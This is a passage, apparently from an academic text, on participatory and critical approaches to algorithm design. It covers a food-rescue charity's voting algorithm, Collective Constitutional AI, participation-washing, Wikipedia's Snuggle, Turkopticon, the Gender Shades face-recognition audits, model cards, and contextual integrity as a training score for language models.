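People are not perfectly consistent, so the program modeled each choice as the result of the scores plus some random noise. In his lecture slides, Procaccia (2026), one of the paper's authors, sets the noise so that a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability Φ(*β·x* − *β·y*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 84% when *x* scores one point higher.

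Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with the learned model. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their rule. In tests on 50 new questions, the learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of a person's answers. One manager's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her answers gave more weight to travel time because the questions reminded her of daily operations. She kept the learned model because she found it more practical. Her case suggests that the way a designer asks can change what people seem to value, and that people do not simply have a fixed set of weights that a designer can measure.

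The models voted by the Borda count. Each model ranks all the organisations, and an organisation earns one point for every other organisation ranked below it. Suppose five models rank a nearby pantry, a shelter across town and a youth club:

| Ranking | Models | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry, shelter, youth club | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Shelter, youth club, pantry | 2 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
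| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The shelter wins because every model ranks it first or second, even though most rank the pantry first. But if the three models in the first row belong to staff and count double, the pantry wins by 12 points to 10.

The charity's vote was weighted by role. All but one of the participants thought it should be, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were only three staff, so each staff member's model had about 15% of the vote, while each recipient organisation's model had 3%. The participants had good reason to respect the staff's experience, but this left the charity, which had always made the decisions, with nearly half the vote, and a dispatcher made the final choice from the twelve highest-ranked organisations.

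Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018. *WeBuildAI* reports that the half of the organisations that received least would have had about 20% of the donations instead of about 5%. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same amount and 100 when one receives everything, fell from 68 to 42. The typical donation would have gone to a poorer neighbourhood, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

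These improvements are large, but it is hard to know how much participation contributed to them. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32, so almost any program that chooses from the full list of organisations would spread the food more evenly than a hurried dispatcher. Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one that the staff or the researchers had designed alone. The test also could not show whether the chosen organisation would have accepted the food, or whether a volunteer would have driven it there.

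Participation had clearer effects on the people involved. They said they trusted the algorithm and the charity more, and the staff learned that they had overestimated how much volunteers minded long drives. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Nearly all the participants were white. By the standard of Design Justice, the project left out the people with the most at stake.

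### What the charity used later

In 2019, the researchers' next step was to put the system into daily use. A tool with a similar purpose, Suggested Nonprofits, became widely available in 2024, according to Food Rescue Hero (2024), which provides the charity's software. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are nearby or have not received anything for a while. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits Lee and a colleague with helping to identify the relevant factors, but does not mention personal models or voting. The tool did not yet use local figures on food insecurity because they were missing for some of the areas it serves.

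The organisation's own figures are encouraging. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of sites with the fewest deliveries have doubled their deliveries since the launch. Some of them would probably have recovered anyway, since a few bad months can put a site in the lowest quarter, and Ridge gives no comparison with sites that lacked the tool. But if most of the gain is real, the charity got much of what it wanted from a short list of sensible factors. The research seems to have influenced which factors the software considers, but the vote that gave other people a share of the power was not used outside the laboratory.

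A vote may matter more where people disagree. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining people's models on three sets of real preferences, including those from the food charity. The participants' weights were so similar that every method treated them all fairly. When the researchers selected people who disagreed more, the methods differed in how fairly they treated them.

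Their standard of fairness is proportional. If a group makes up 40% of the voters, the final ranking should agree with the group's ranking on at least 40% of the pairs of items, averaged over many decisions. Averaging everyone's weights can fail this standard badly. Suppose 60% of people give a factor a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −1. The average is 0.2, which always produces the ranking the majority wanted.

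Baharav and colleagues propose averaging directions instead. Each person's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and here the two groups' arrows point in opposite directions. The "angular mean" lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 from the minority's. When the items vary evenly in all directions, the majority agrees with 60% of the resulting pairwise rankings and the minority with 40%. But in this extreme case, an arrow at that angle gives most of its weight to a factor neither group cared about, so the minority might not recognise the result as a compromise even though it gets its share of agreement.

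### Public principles for a language model

Developers can write down how a language model should behave, even though it has no short list of factors to weigh. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, they write a list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers then use many such choices to train the final model. Since the principles are in ordinary language, the public could in theory write them.

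Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to direct technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

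The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and each participant had to vote on at least 30, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training principles could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

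The researchers chose among them using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted people into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of a large group and 50% of a small one agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The lowest score among the chosen statements was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each.

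The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's.

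About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. The two models scored almost the same in mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

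On political questions, the model with the public's principles represented the public's opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The result makes sense if people want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their views. It also shows that a model can follow a group's principles without resembling the group in its opinions.

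*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus measure is a partial answer, since a small group that strongly disagrees can keep a statement out. But it protects only the groups the software detects. If deaf people made up 1% of the sample and voted like everyone else on most statements, their objection to one of them would hardly affect the score. The measure also removes statements that divide the groups, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the matters where people most need a fair procedure.

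### What companies did with the public's answers

Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 reports that the company added a principle from the public's list, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. This is more than most consultations achieve, but the company chose which principle to take. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The public vote does not seem to have become its normal way of writing principles.

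OpenAI ran a related exercise in 2025. It asked about a thousand people in various countries to judge possible answers to contested questions, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The public's role was again advisory, and OpenAI decided to change some passages as a result and to postpone or reject other changes.

Even an adopted principle may have little effect. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether their model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. It found that trained models did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with those describing good behavior. More than half of the public's principles were of the second kind, so a model might follow Anthropic's list more faithfully than the public's. Further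 research could correct this, since the weakness is in the training, not the public's proposals.

### Participation-washing

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues examined how much influence participants usually have. They reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Their scale runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. Most of the projects were near the consulting end. Participants typically commented on a system or stated their preferences, but rarely helped decide what it was for or whether to build it.

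The food charity gave its participants more say than this, because their models directly produced the rankings. But the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, and the researchers chose the factors based on earlier interviews. In Anthropic's experiment, the public could influence how the chatbot answered but not what data it learned from, who could buy it or what it cost. The graphic workers had the most say over the purpose of their system, because their own union had started the project.

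In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look fair or democratic. They point out that machine learning already depends on mass participation. People label images, rate answers and prove to websites that they are not robots, often for little or no pay and without any say in the result. They call this "participation as work" and distinguish it from consultation and from "participation as justice", which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. A company that counts work or consultation as justice gets free advice and a better reputation.

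The charge fits some projects better than others. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour, showed them how their models had affected the rankings and reported the project's gaps. Huang and colleagues released their data and warned that their method might distract from other decisions in which the public has no part. This openness makes the charge easier to check, but it gives participants no power. A better test is whether participants can make the organisation do something it would rather not do. Members of the survey panel could only quit the survey, while the Nordic union could apply pressure by withholding its members' cooperation.

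Participation can also mean building a tool that serves the affected group's own interests. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, review the people who hire them. The paper also counts choosing not to take part as a possible form of participation. An organisation that accepts this has to record why people stayed away, and cannot treat those who turned up as the whole community.

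### General-purpose models

Lee and colleagues were able to meet representatives of everyone except the charity's clients. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may have hundreds of millions of users, who ask it about homework, divorce and tax, and it affects many more people who never use it. No group can foresee all these uses, and the principles that people from very different places agree on are likely to be vague. A principle such as "be respectful" gives little guidance on how to answer a teenager who wants to leave her parents' religion.

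One reply is that democracies have long governed large populations by electing representatives, or by drawing a random sample of citizens and giving them time to learn and deliberate. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "democracy levels" for how far an organisation has handed a decision to a democratic process. A company could commit in advance to accept the outcome of that process on a specific question, such as what its model may say about elections. These methods deal with the number of people better than with their variety, because a national sample cannot bind users in other countries.

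Harini Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, suggest moving much of the participation closer to where people use a model. Patients and nurses may have little to contribute to training a general model, but they know a lot about how a hospital should use one to summarise medical notes. Between the general model and its specific uses, Suresh and colleagues propose a layer of shared tools and rules for a whole field, such as medicine or journalism, so that each hospital doesn't have to develop its own from the beginning. People can then answer more specific questions. However, the hospital still depends on a developer who can change or withdraw the underlying model, much as the designers of the purchasing agent depended on a marketplace.

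A third proposal would change how the model itself is built. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that combine many smaller models from different contributors, so that a group could add a component rather than submit comments. It suggests making decisions by Borda count, as the food charity's models did, and dividing money by Shapley value. This pays each contributor according to how much their component improves the result, averaged over every order in which the components could have joined. If a medical model adds 10 points when it joins first and 4 when it joins after a similar one, its value in a system of two is 7.

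Such payments could give contributors a reason to take part, but they reward what improves the system's score. A component for a language with few speakers might add almost nothing to an average over all users, however much it matters to those speakers. The researchers also assembled and ran their test systems themselves, and they say they did not implement collective governance. To have a lasting say, contributors would need the right to decide how the parts are combined and to remove their own. These rights are easier to guarantee if a community owns its models and data.

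## Tools and audits that critics build to challenge existing systems

People can help design a system only if its owner lets them. Critics who are not invited sometimes build their own tools instead. These tools may run on top of the existing system or test it from outside, and they show users or the public something the owner has ignored or hidden. Building one takes far fewer resources than building a rival system and seldom requires anyone's permission. But the owner stays in control, and may benefit if the tool makes the system more bearable.

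### Keeping the dispute visible

In 2002, the artist Natalie Jeremijenko and her collaborators put wheels and pollution sensors on toy robot dogs and set them loose on the site of a former glass factory in the Bronx. *Adversarial Design* (DiSalvo, 2012) opens with this scene. The dogs were crude instruments, but each release was a media event that raised the question of who gets to measure pollution.

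The design researcher Carl DiSalvo distinguishes such projects from "design for politics", which improves how government works or makes it easier to take part in. A clearer ballot paper would be an example. In *How can design contribute to democracy?* (2018), an interview with the Italian design magazine Domus, he called design for politics important but said it reduces democracy to a series of mechanisms. He follows Mouffe, whose agonism was also the basis for the objection to Feenberg's hopes for agreement. Adversarial design makes conflict visible instead of trying to remove it. By this standard, the robot dogs can succeed by starting an argument, even if nobody cleans up the site.

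Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology turned a similar idea into requirements. Their *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) lists features that let people challenge a system's outputs or rules and get them changed. Suppose a city uses a machine-learning system to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The system would have built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, and caseworkers could overrule it. Claimants would get an explanation and could ask a person to review the decision, and outside groups would have the means to test the system. Alfrink and colleagues also recommend third-party oversight and agonistic debate during development.

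An appeal can correct one decision without changing the rule behind it. If 300 claimants win their appeals because the model treats frequent moves as a sign of fraud, the next person who moves often will face the same investigation unless someone has a duty to change the model. Being able to appeal may not make people feel fairly treated either. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) showed Facebook users several ways to appeal an account suspension, and none made the process seem fairer than having no appeal.

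Alfrink's group later made a video about an imaginary, contestable version of the camera cars that cities use to scan their streets, and discussed it with 17 civil servants. Much of the discussion was about the city's capacity to respond to challenges, which no interface can provide. Contestable AI therefore depends on an owner who is willing to be challenged and has the staff to respond, whereas the makers of Snuggle and Turkopticon built their tools without waiting for such an owner.

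### Snuggle and Wikipedia's newcomers

After Wikipedia began to grow rapidly in 2005, its volunteers felt they had to watch every edit and came to rely on software such as Huggle. Huggle shows users a queue of recent edits, ranked by how suspicious they look. One click removes an edit, sends its author a ready-made warning and marks the author as a possible vandal.

In *Snuggle* (2014), Halfaker, Geiger and Terveen argued that Wikipedia's anti-vandalism software treats newcomers as suspects. By 2010, bots and semi-automated tools were the first point of contact for 75% of newcomers. Volunteers were deleting good-faith contributions at more than three times the 2006 rate, although newcomers' edits had not got worse, and many promising newcomers left. Users of Huggle, one of the semi-automated tools, often mistook edits about the Egyptian footballer Mohamed Homos for vandalism because he is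 usually known by his surname.

The researchers built a second program that reversed Huggle's assumptions. They did not want to get rid of Huggle, because Wikipedia needed protection. When one anti-vandalism program broke down in 2011, volunteers took almost twice as long to remove vandalism.

| | Huggle | Snuggle |
|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | A single edit | A newcomer's record since registering, for up to 30 days |
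| What comes first | The most suspicious edits | The newcomers most likely to mean well |
| What the user can do | Accept the edit, or remove it and send a warning | Write a personal message, invite the newcomer to a help forum, or report a vandal |

Around 1,000 people a day registered and made at least one edit, so the program had to rank them. It could not rank them by how many of their edits others had removed, because it was looking for well-meaning people whose edits others had removed. Halfaker and his co-authors therefore borrowed scores from STiki, another anti-vandalism program, which estimates how likely each edit is to be vandalism. They took 152 newcomers whom people had already judged desirable or undesirable, and used half of them to learn how the scores were distributed in each group. Snuggle then ranked each newcomer by this ratio:

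desirability ratio = [p(scores | desirable) × p(desirable)] ÷ [p(scores | undesirable) × p(undesirable)]

Here p(scores | desirable) is the probability that a desirable newcomer's first edits receive those scores, and p(desirable) is the share of newcomers who are desirable. Suppose that share is 60%, and desirable newcomers are four times as likely as undesirable ones to receive a certain set of scores. The ratio is 4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 6, so the odds are six to one that a newcomer with those scores means well.

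On the other half of the sample, the method reached an AUC of 0.877, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen desirable newcomer above a randomly chosen undesirable one about 88% of the time. With only 76 people in the test, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

Wikipedia's editors influenced Snuggle's design through a public discussion page, where 23 of them left 107 messages. Editors who also used anti-vandalism tools stressed that Snuggle should let them report troublemakers to an administrator.

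Halfaker and colleagues then interviewed 14 experienced editors while they tried the program. All of them found a newcomer who needed help within seconds. One noticed that someone had wrongly received a warning for vandalism, wrote to offer help and added, "Keep up the good work." Others disliked having to judge a person from a short record. Some were happy to sort newcomers into categories but did not want to talk to them.

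The interviews show that Snuggle made mistaken warnings easy to see, but not that newcomers stayed longer. The editors interviewed came from projects that already helped beginners. The paper gives no figures on how many people used Snuggle after its launch, and Huggle remained in use.

Snuggle's distinction between an edit's harm and its author's intent spread further than the program itself. Halfaker later led work on ORES, a scoring service for Wikipedia that estimated separately whether an edit did damage and whether its author meant well. In 2017, Wikipedia began to offer filters based on both estimates, so editors could look for harmful edits by people who were probably trying to help. The filters made the distinction part of Wikipedia's ordinary system, though the same scores also help vandal-fighters work faster.

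### Turkopticon and the people who hire crowd workers

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, employers post small tasks such as labelling a picture or copying out a receipt. Jeff Bezos introduced it in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". Employers can have a program send out tasks and collect the answers without ever dealing with a worker. In *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman explain how this arrangement favours employers. An employer can refuse to pay for finished work and still keep it. Each refusal also lowers the worker's approval rating, which employers use to decide who may see their better tasks.

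Lilly Irani and Six Silberman began by posting a task that asked workers to write a "Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who answered, 35 complained that employers regularly rejected work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment, since employers could take 30 days to decide whether to accept work. Some workers wanted a union and others opposed one, so Irani and Silberman built something that people could use whatever their view.

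Turkopticon is a browser add-on that finds employers' identification numbers on Amazon's pages and puts a button next to each employer's name. When workers move the mouse over the button, they see how others have rated the employer for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. The add-on gives no overall score, because a worker who needs money this week may care more about prompt payment than polite replies. Reviewers must also write a comment, which helps readers judge whether to believe the ratings.

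The review site needed reviews to be useful, so the crowdsourcing company DoloresLabs paid workers to write the first 300. The company hoped to make the market better informed, while Irani and Silberman wanted to draw attention to exploitation. Workers feared retaliation if they were identified, but full anonymity would have made it easier for employers to post fake praise of themselves. The site therefore hid part of each reviewer's email address and linked the address to all of that person's other reviews.

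The ratings had limits, since a job that paid $2 an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States. Irani and Silberman disliked reducing people's experience to numbers, but they accepted it because workers had to choose quickly among many employers.

By 2016, Turkopticon had over 55,000 registered users, 287,000 reviews of 42,000 employers, and about 20,000 monthly visitors. The ratings were also useful. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov tested employers by doing their tasks. Effective pay was 40% higher with well-rated employers, whose tasks took less time and who rejected less work. In another experiment, a good reputation helped employers get work done faster without loss of quality.

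These results show that workers who could choose well-rated employers were better off, but not that bad employers reformed. The worst jobs may have gone to people who had never heard of Turkopticon.

### Whether Turkopticon helped Amazon

Irani and Silberman had hoped to embarrass Amazon into building a rating system of its own. According to a Q&A published by IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, Amazon's executives instead said that "the community handles the problems". The Q&A also suggests that an easy improvement would be to show how often each employer rejects work, since Amazon already had the data.

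In 2013, Irani and Silberman admitted that Turkopticon "sustains and legitimizes" Mechanical Turk by protecting its workers. In *Turkopticon* (2025), Irani writes more bluntly that Amazon co-opted the tool and left its makers and the workers' forums to do the repairs without pay. The volunteers who maintained it were burning out, and after ten years of reviews Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the harm workers reported.

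It is hard to say whether Mechanical Turk would have lost many workers without Turkopticon. There were always more people looking for tasks than tasks to do, so Amazon could lose some without running short. But removing the tool would certainly have hurt the workers who used it, so its makers kept it running despite their doubts.

From 2019, Irani helped workers take over the project. Forty of them joined workshops on its future, and a core group of workers and allies began to run it. In a 2020 survey, the overwhelming majority agreed that Amazon should stop "mass rejections", in which an employer refuses to pay for a large batch of work at once. The organisers collected a few thousand signatures asking Amazon to count no more than about ten rejections a day against a worker's rating when an employer rejects everything.

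Amazon met the organisers but did not change the rule. In 2022, a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Six months later, Amazon admitted that the rejections were a mistake but refused to compensate the workers. The organisers have had more success with individual cases. They have a working relationship with Amazon's staff, send them a weekly report on bad employers, and help people whose accounts Amazon has suspended by mistake. In 2024 they decided to work on behalf of data workers on all platforms.

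### Why its makers came to distrust praise for "design"

Turkopticon drew attention to working conditions, as its makers had intended, but they came to dislike much of the press coverage. In *Stories We Tell About Labor*, Irani and Silberman (2016) count 15 news articles between 2009 and 2015, with headlines such as "Mechanical Turk: Amazon's New Underclass". Workers who followed the coverage noticed that the articles told the same story, in which technologists created a digital sweatshop and better ones came to the rescue. Irani and Silberman call this the "design savior complex".

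The story left out what the workers had built. They ran large forums where they taught each other the job, shared good tasks and sometimes organised refusals. One worker, called Miku, had set up a copy of Turkopticon for times when the main site was slow, which Turkopticon's designers discovered only in 2013. Another wrote a program that added Turkopticon's ratings to forum posts. The designers refused a start-up's offer to buy Turkopticon because most of its value came from the workers' reviews.

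The coverage could also harm workers directly. Kristy Milland, who ran one of the forums, pointed out that articles meant to shock readers with pay of $1 or $2 an hour also advertised those rates. New employers arrived expecting to pay that little.

Irani and Silberman responded by refusing to help journalists who would not also speak to workers. They also supported the Dynamo project, through which Milland organised a workers' letter-writing campaign to Bezos. This time, the newspapers wrote about workers as organisers. The correction was sensible, but better publicity did not give the workers more power over Amazon either. *From critical design to critical infrastructure* had already said that Turkopticon's makers never meant it to solve the problems of crowdsourcing, because the economic forces behind those problems were too large.

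### What Gender Shades measured

An audit tests a system methodically, and outsiders can often run one without seeing the code. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, audited three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they first examined two photo collections that researchers used to test face software. People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one and 86% of the other, so a program could fail badly on darker faces and still score well.

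Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, grouping the six points of a dermatologists' scale into lighter and darker. Then they ran the photographs through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

The programs were right between 88% and 94% of the time overall, but their accuracy differed widely between groups and was lowest for women with darker skin. An audit that looked only at gender or only at skin colour would have found a smaller gap.

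Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) compares the three companies with Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
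| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The companies named in the first audit had improved within months, and all of them, even IBM, had lower error rates than Amazon and Kairos. This is good evidence that public embarrassment works, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they had improved too. The named companies may also have already had better versions in development.

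The improvement could also do harm, because the critique of unequal accuracy became a reason to collect more photographs of faces. In 2019, IBM released about a million photographs from Flickr to help developers make face recognition fairer. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but nobody had asked the people in them.

It also left Nabil Hassein's objection unanswered, since a more accurate program may be more useful for surveillance. Raji and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that a narrow audit can encourage companies to fix only what the auditors measure. The results of these audits helped people who wanted better products, but campaigners also used them to argue for bans and withdrawals of face recognition.

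Bhaskar Mitra, who studies search engines, argues in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) that research on fairness usually ends up serving companies. He says researchers define a good system without saying what kind of society they want, so companies can adopt the word "fairness" and remove whatever threatens their power. His example is an image search for "CEO" that shows mostly white men. A developer could adjust the mix of faces, or use some of the page to explain how employers have undervalued the work of women and people of colour.

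Mitra finds little evidence that dominant search platforms have applied fairness research in ways that advance social justice. *Gender Shades* did better, because it measurably changed products people were buying. But Mitra is right that the developer in his example must choose between defending the search engine against a charge of bias and changing what people learn from it.

### Face recognition since the audits

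*Gender Shades* tested programs that guess gender, a different task from identifying someone. For a police suspect, the most important error is a false match, in which the software links a photograph to the wrong person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. However, some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large collection showed no detectable gap in false matches.

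Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but many of the algorithms that NIST tests still have different false match rates for different demographic groups. Organisations also keep using older software. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that Britain's National Physical Laboratory had tested the program police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so errors still varied by both race and gender, the pattern Buolamwini and Gebru had looked for.

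The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The leaders reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests.

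For a time, police leaders knew about the disparity and had a way to reduce it, but they chose to get more leads instead. A better algorithm may well solve this particular problem, but when an audit shows what an organisation is doing wrong, someone else still has to be able to make it stop.

### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru and other critics also wanted developers to publish this kind of information themselves. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their performance. Under their proposal, developers would state who created a dataset and why, what it contains, whether the people in it consented, what it shouldn't be used for, and who maintains it.

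*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, does the same for a trained model. A card reports accuracy separately for different groups and combinations of groups. If Microsoft had published such a card in 2017, its customers could have seen the 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women without an outside audit.

Many of the researchers who proposed model cards worked at Google, so these critics were partly insiders. Companies adopted the idea quickly. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, made cards a standard part of each model's page, and large AI companies now usually publish a model card or a longer "system card" with a new model.

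Developers often leave model cards incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. About 74% had a section on training, but far fewer had the sections that critics most wanted, with 17% covering limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models and found that weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This gives developers a reason to write better cards, but it also suggests that a card can serve as advertising.

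More recent evidence is also discouraging. Yang and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over two million public models by 2025, and that their documentation often lacks an update history or fairness measures. They add that model cards are hard to keep up to date as a model changes.

The largest developers have more staff to write documentation, but they disclose selectively too. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their leading models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and the group of companies, so the fall exaggerates any loss of openness. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which datasheets were meant to document.

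A model card is also less useful when it comes late. In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public about three weeks before it published the model card, so people deciding whether to use the model in those weeks did not have the document meant to inform them.

Model cards have changed what people expect of developers, and an empty section at least gives a critic something specific to ask about. But the developer chooses what to test and report, and a long card can make a product look responsible while omitting the fact a customer most needs. European Union law has removed some of that choice since August 2025 by requiring developers who release a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content.

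## Philosophical theories as methods for training and testing language models

A model card records which tests a developer chose to run after building a model. Researchers can also use a critic's theory earlier, by turning it into the score a model learns from or a test it has to pass. They have done this most thoroughly with a theory of privacy. They have also built an AI political mediator named after Habermas and proposed replacements for the usual practice of training models on people's preferences.

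### Nissenbaum's objection to notice and consent

Most websites and apps handle privacy by notice and consent. The company publishes a policy, and anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) argued that clearer policies would not fix this approach. A policy that describes every flow of data is too long for people to read, but a short one leaves out details that might change their minds, such as which other firms receive the data. She calls this the "transparency paradox". Patients who consent to surgery seldom grasp all the risks either, but unlike people online, they can rely on the surgeon's training, professional codes and outside oversight.

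Nissenbaum's alternative is contextual integrity, which she set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this theory, people and companies respect privacy when they let information flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as confidence, consent or legal duty). A description that omits any of the five is ambiguous.

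Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that can read her email and calendar. She asks it to book a doctor's appointment about her back pain. Her manager then writes to ask why she will be away on Tuesday afternoon, and later she applies for sick leave.

| | Booking | Manager's question | Sick-leave application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's assistant | Ana's assistant | Ana's assistant |
| Recipient | Clinic receptionist | Manager | Personnel office |
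| Subject | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Information type | Name, phone number, back pain | Back pain | Date and time of the appointment |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange treatment | On request, without Ana's knowledge | On Ana's instruction, under the leave rules |
| Appropriate? | Yes | No | Yes |

The assistant should tell the manager only that Ana is unavailable from two to four. A filter that blocked all medical information would also stop the booking. Consent does not distinguish the booking from disclosure to the manager either, if Ana once accepted terms that let the assistant share her data "to provide the service".

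Nissenbaum accepts that a flow of information can be justified even if it breaks a norm. She compares the new practice with the old one by asking whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it helps the setting fulfil its purpose. Employers have an interest in hiring healthy people, so comparing interests alone might favour them. But patients who fear that an employer will find out about their health may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare and can endanger other people. The same reasoning can also count against a patient, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

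She begins with a presumption in favour of established norms. She admits that critical theorists may call this naive, since powerful people often set these norms, and hopes that the comparison will expose where this has happened. A method that keeps the norms but drops the comparison would therefore lose most of what makes the theory critical.

### Training a model to respect the norms

Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theory into a training method. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers had GPT-4 invent about 700 scenarios, each with a task, a sender, a recipient, a subject and a transmission principle. GPT-4 also sorted the available information into items the task required and items the model should withhold.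 *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives the score for an answer in the correct format:

score = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

Suppose the required keywords for Ana's booking are "Ana", "back pain" and "Tuesday", and the restricted ones are "divorce" and "salary". A message with all three required keywords and "divorce" scores 3/3 − 1/2 = 0.5. Messages with all five keywords or none of them score 0, so the model can't raise its score by sharing everything or by refusing to help.

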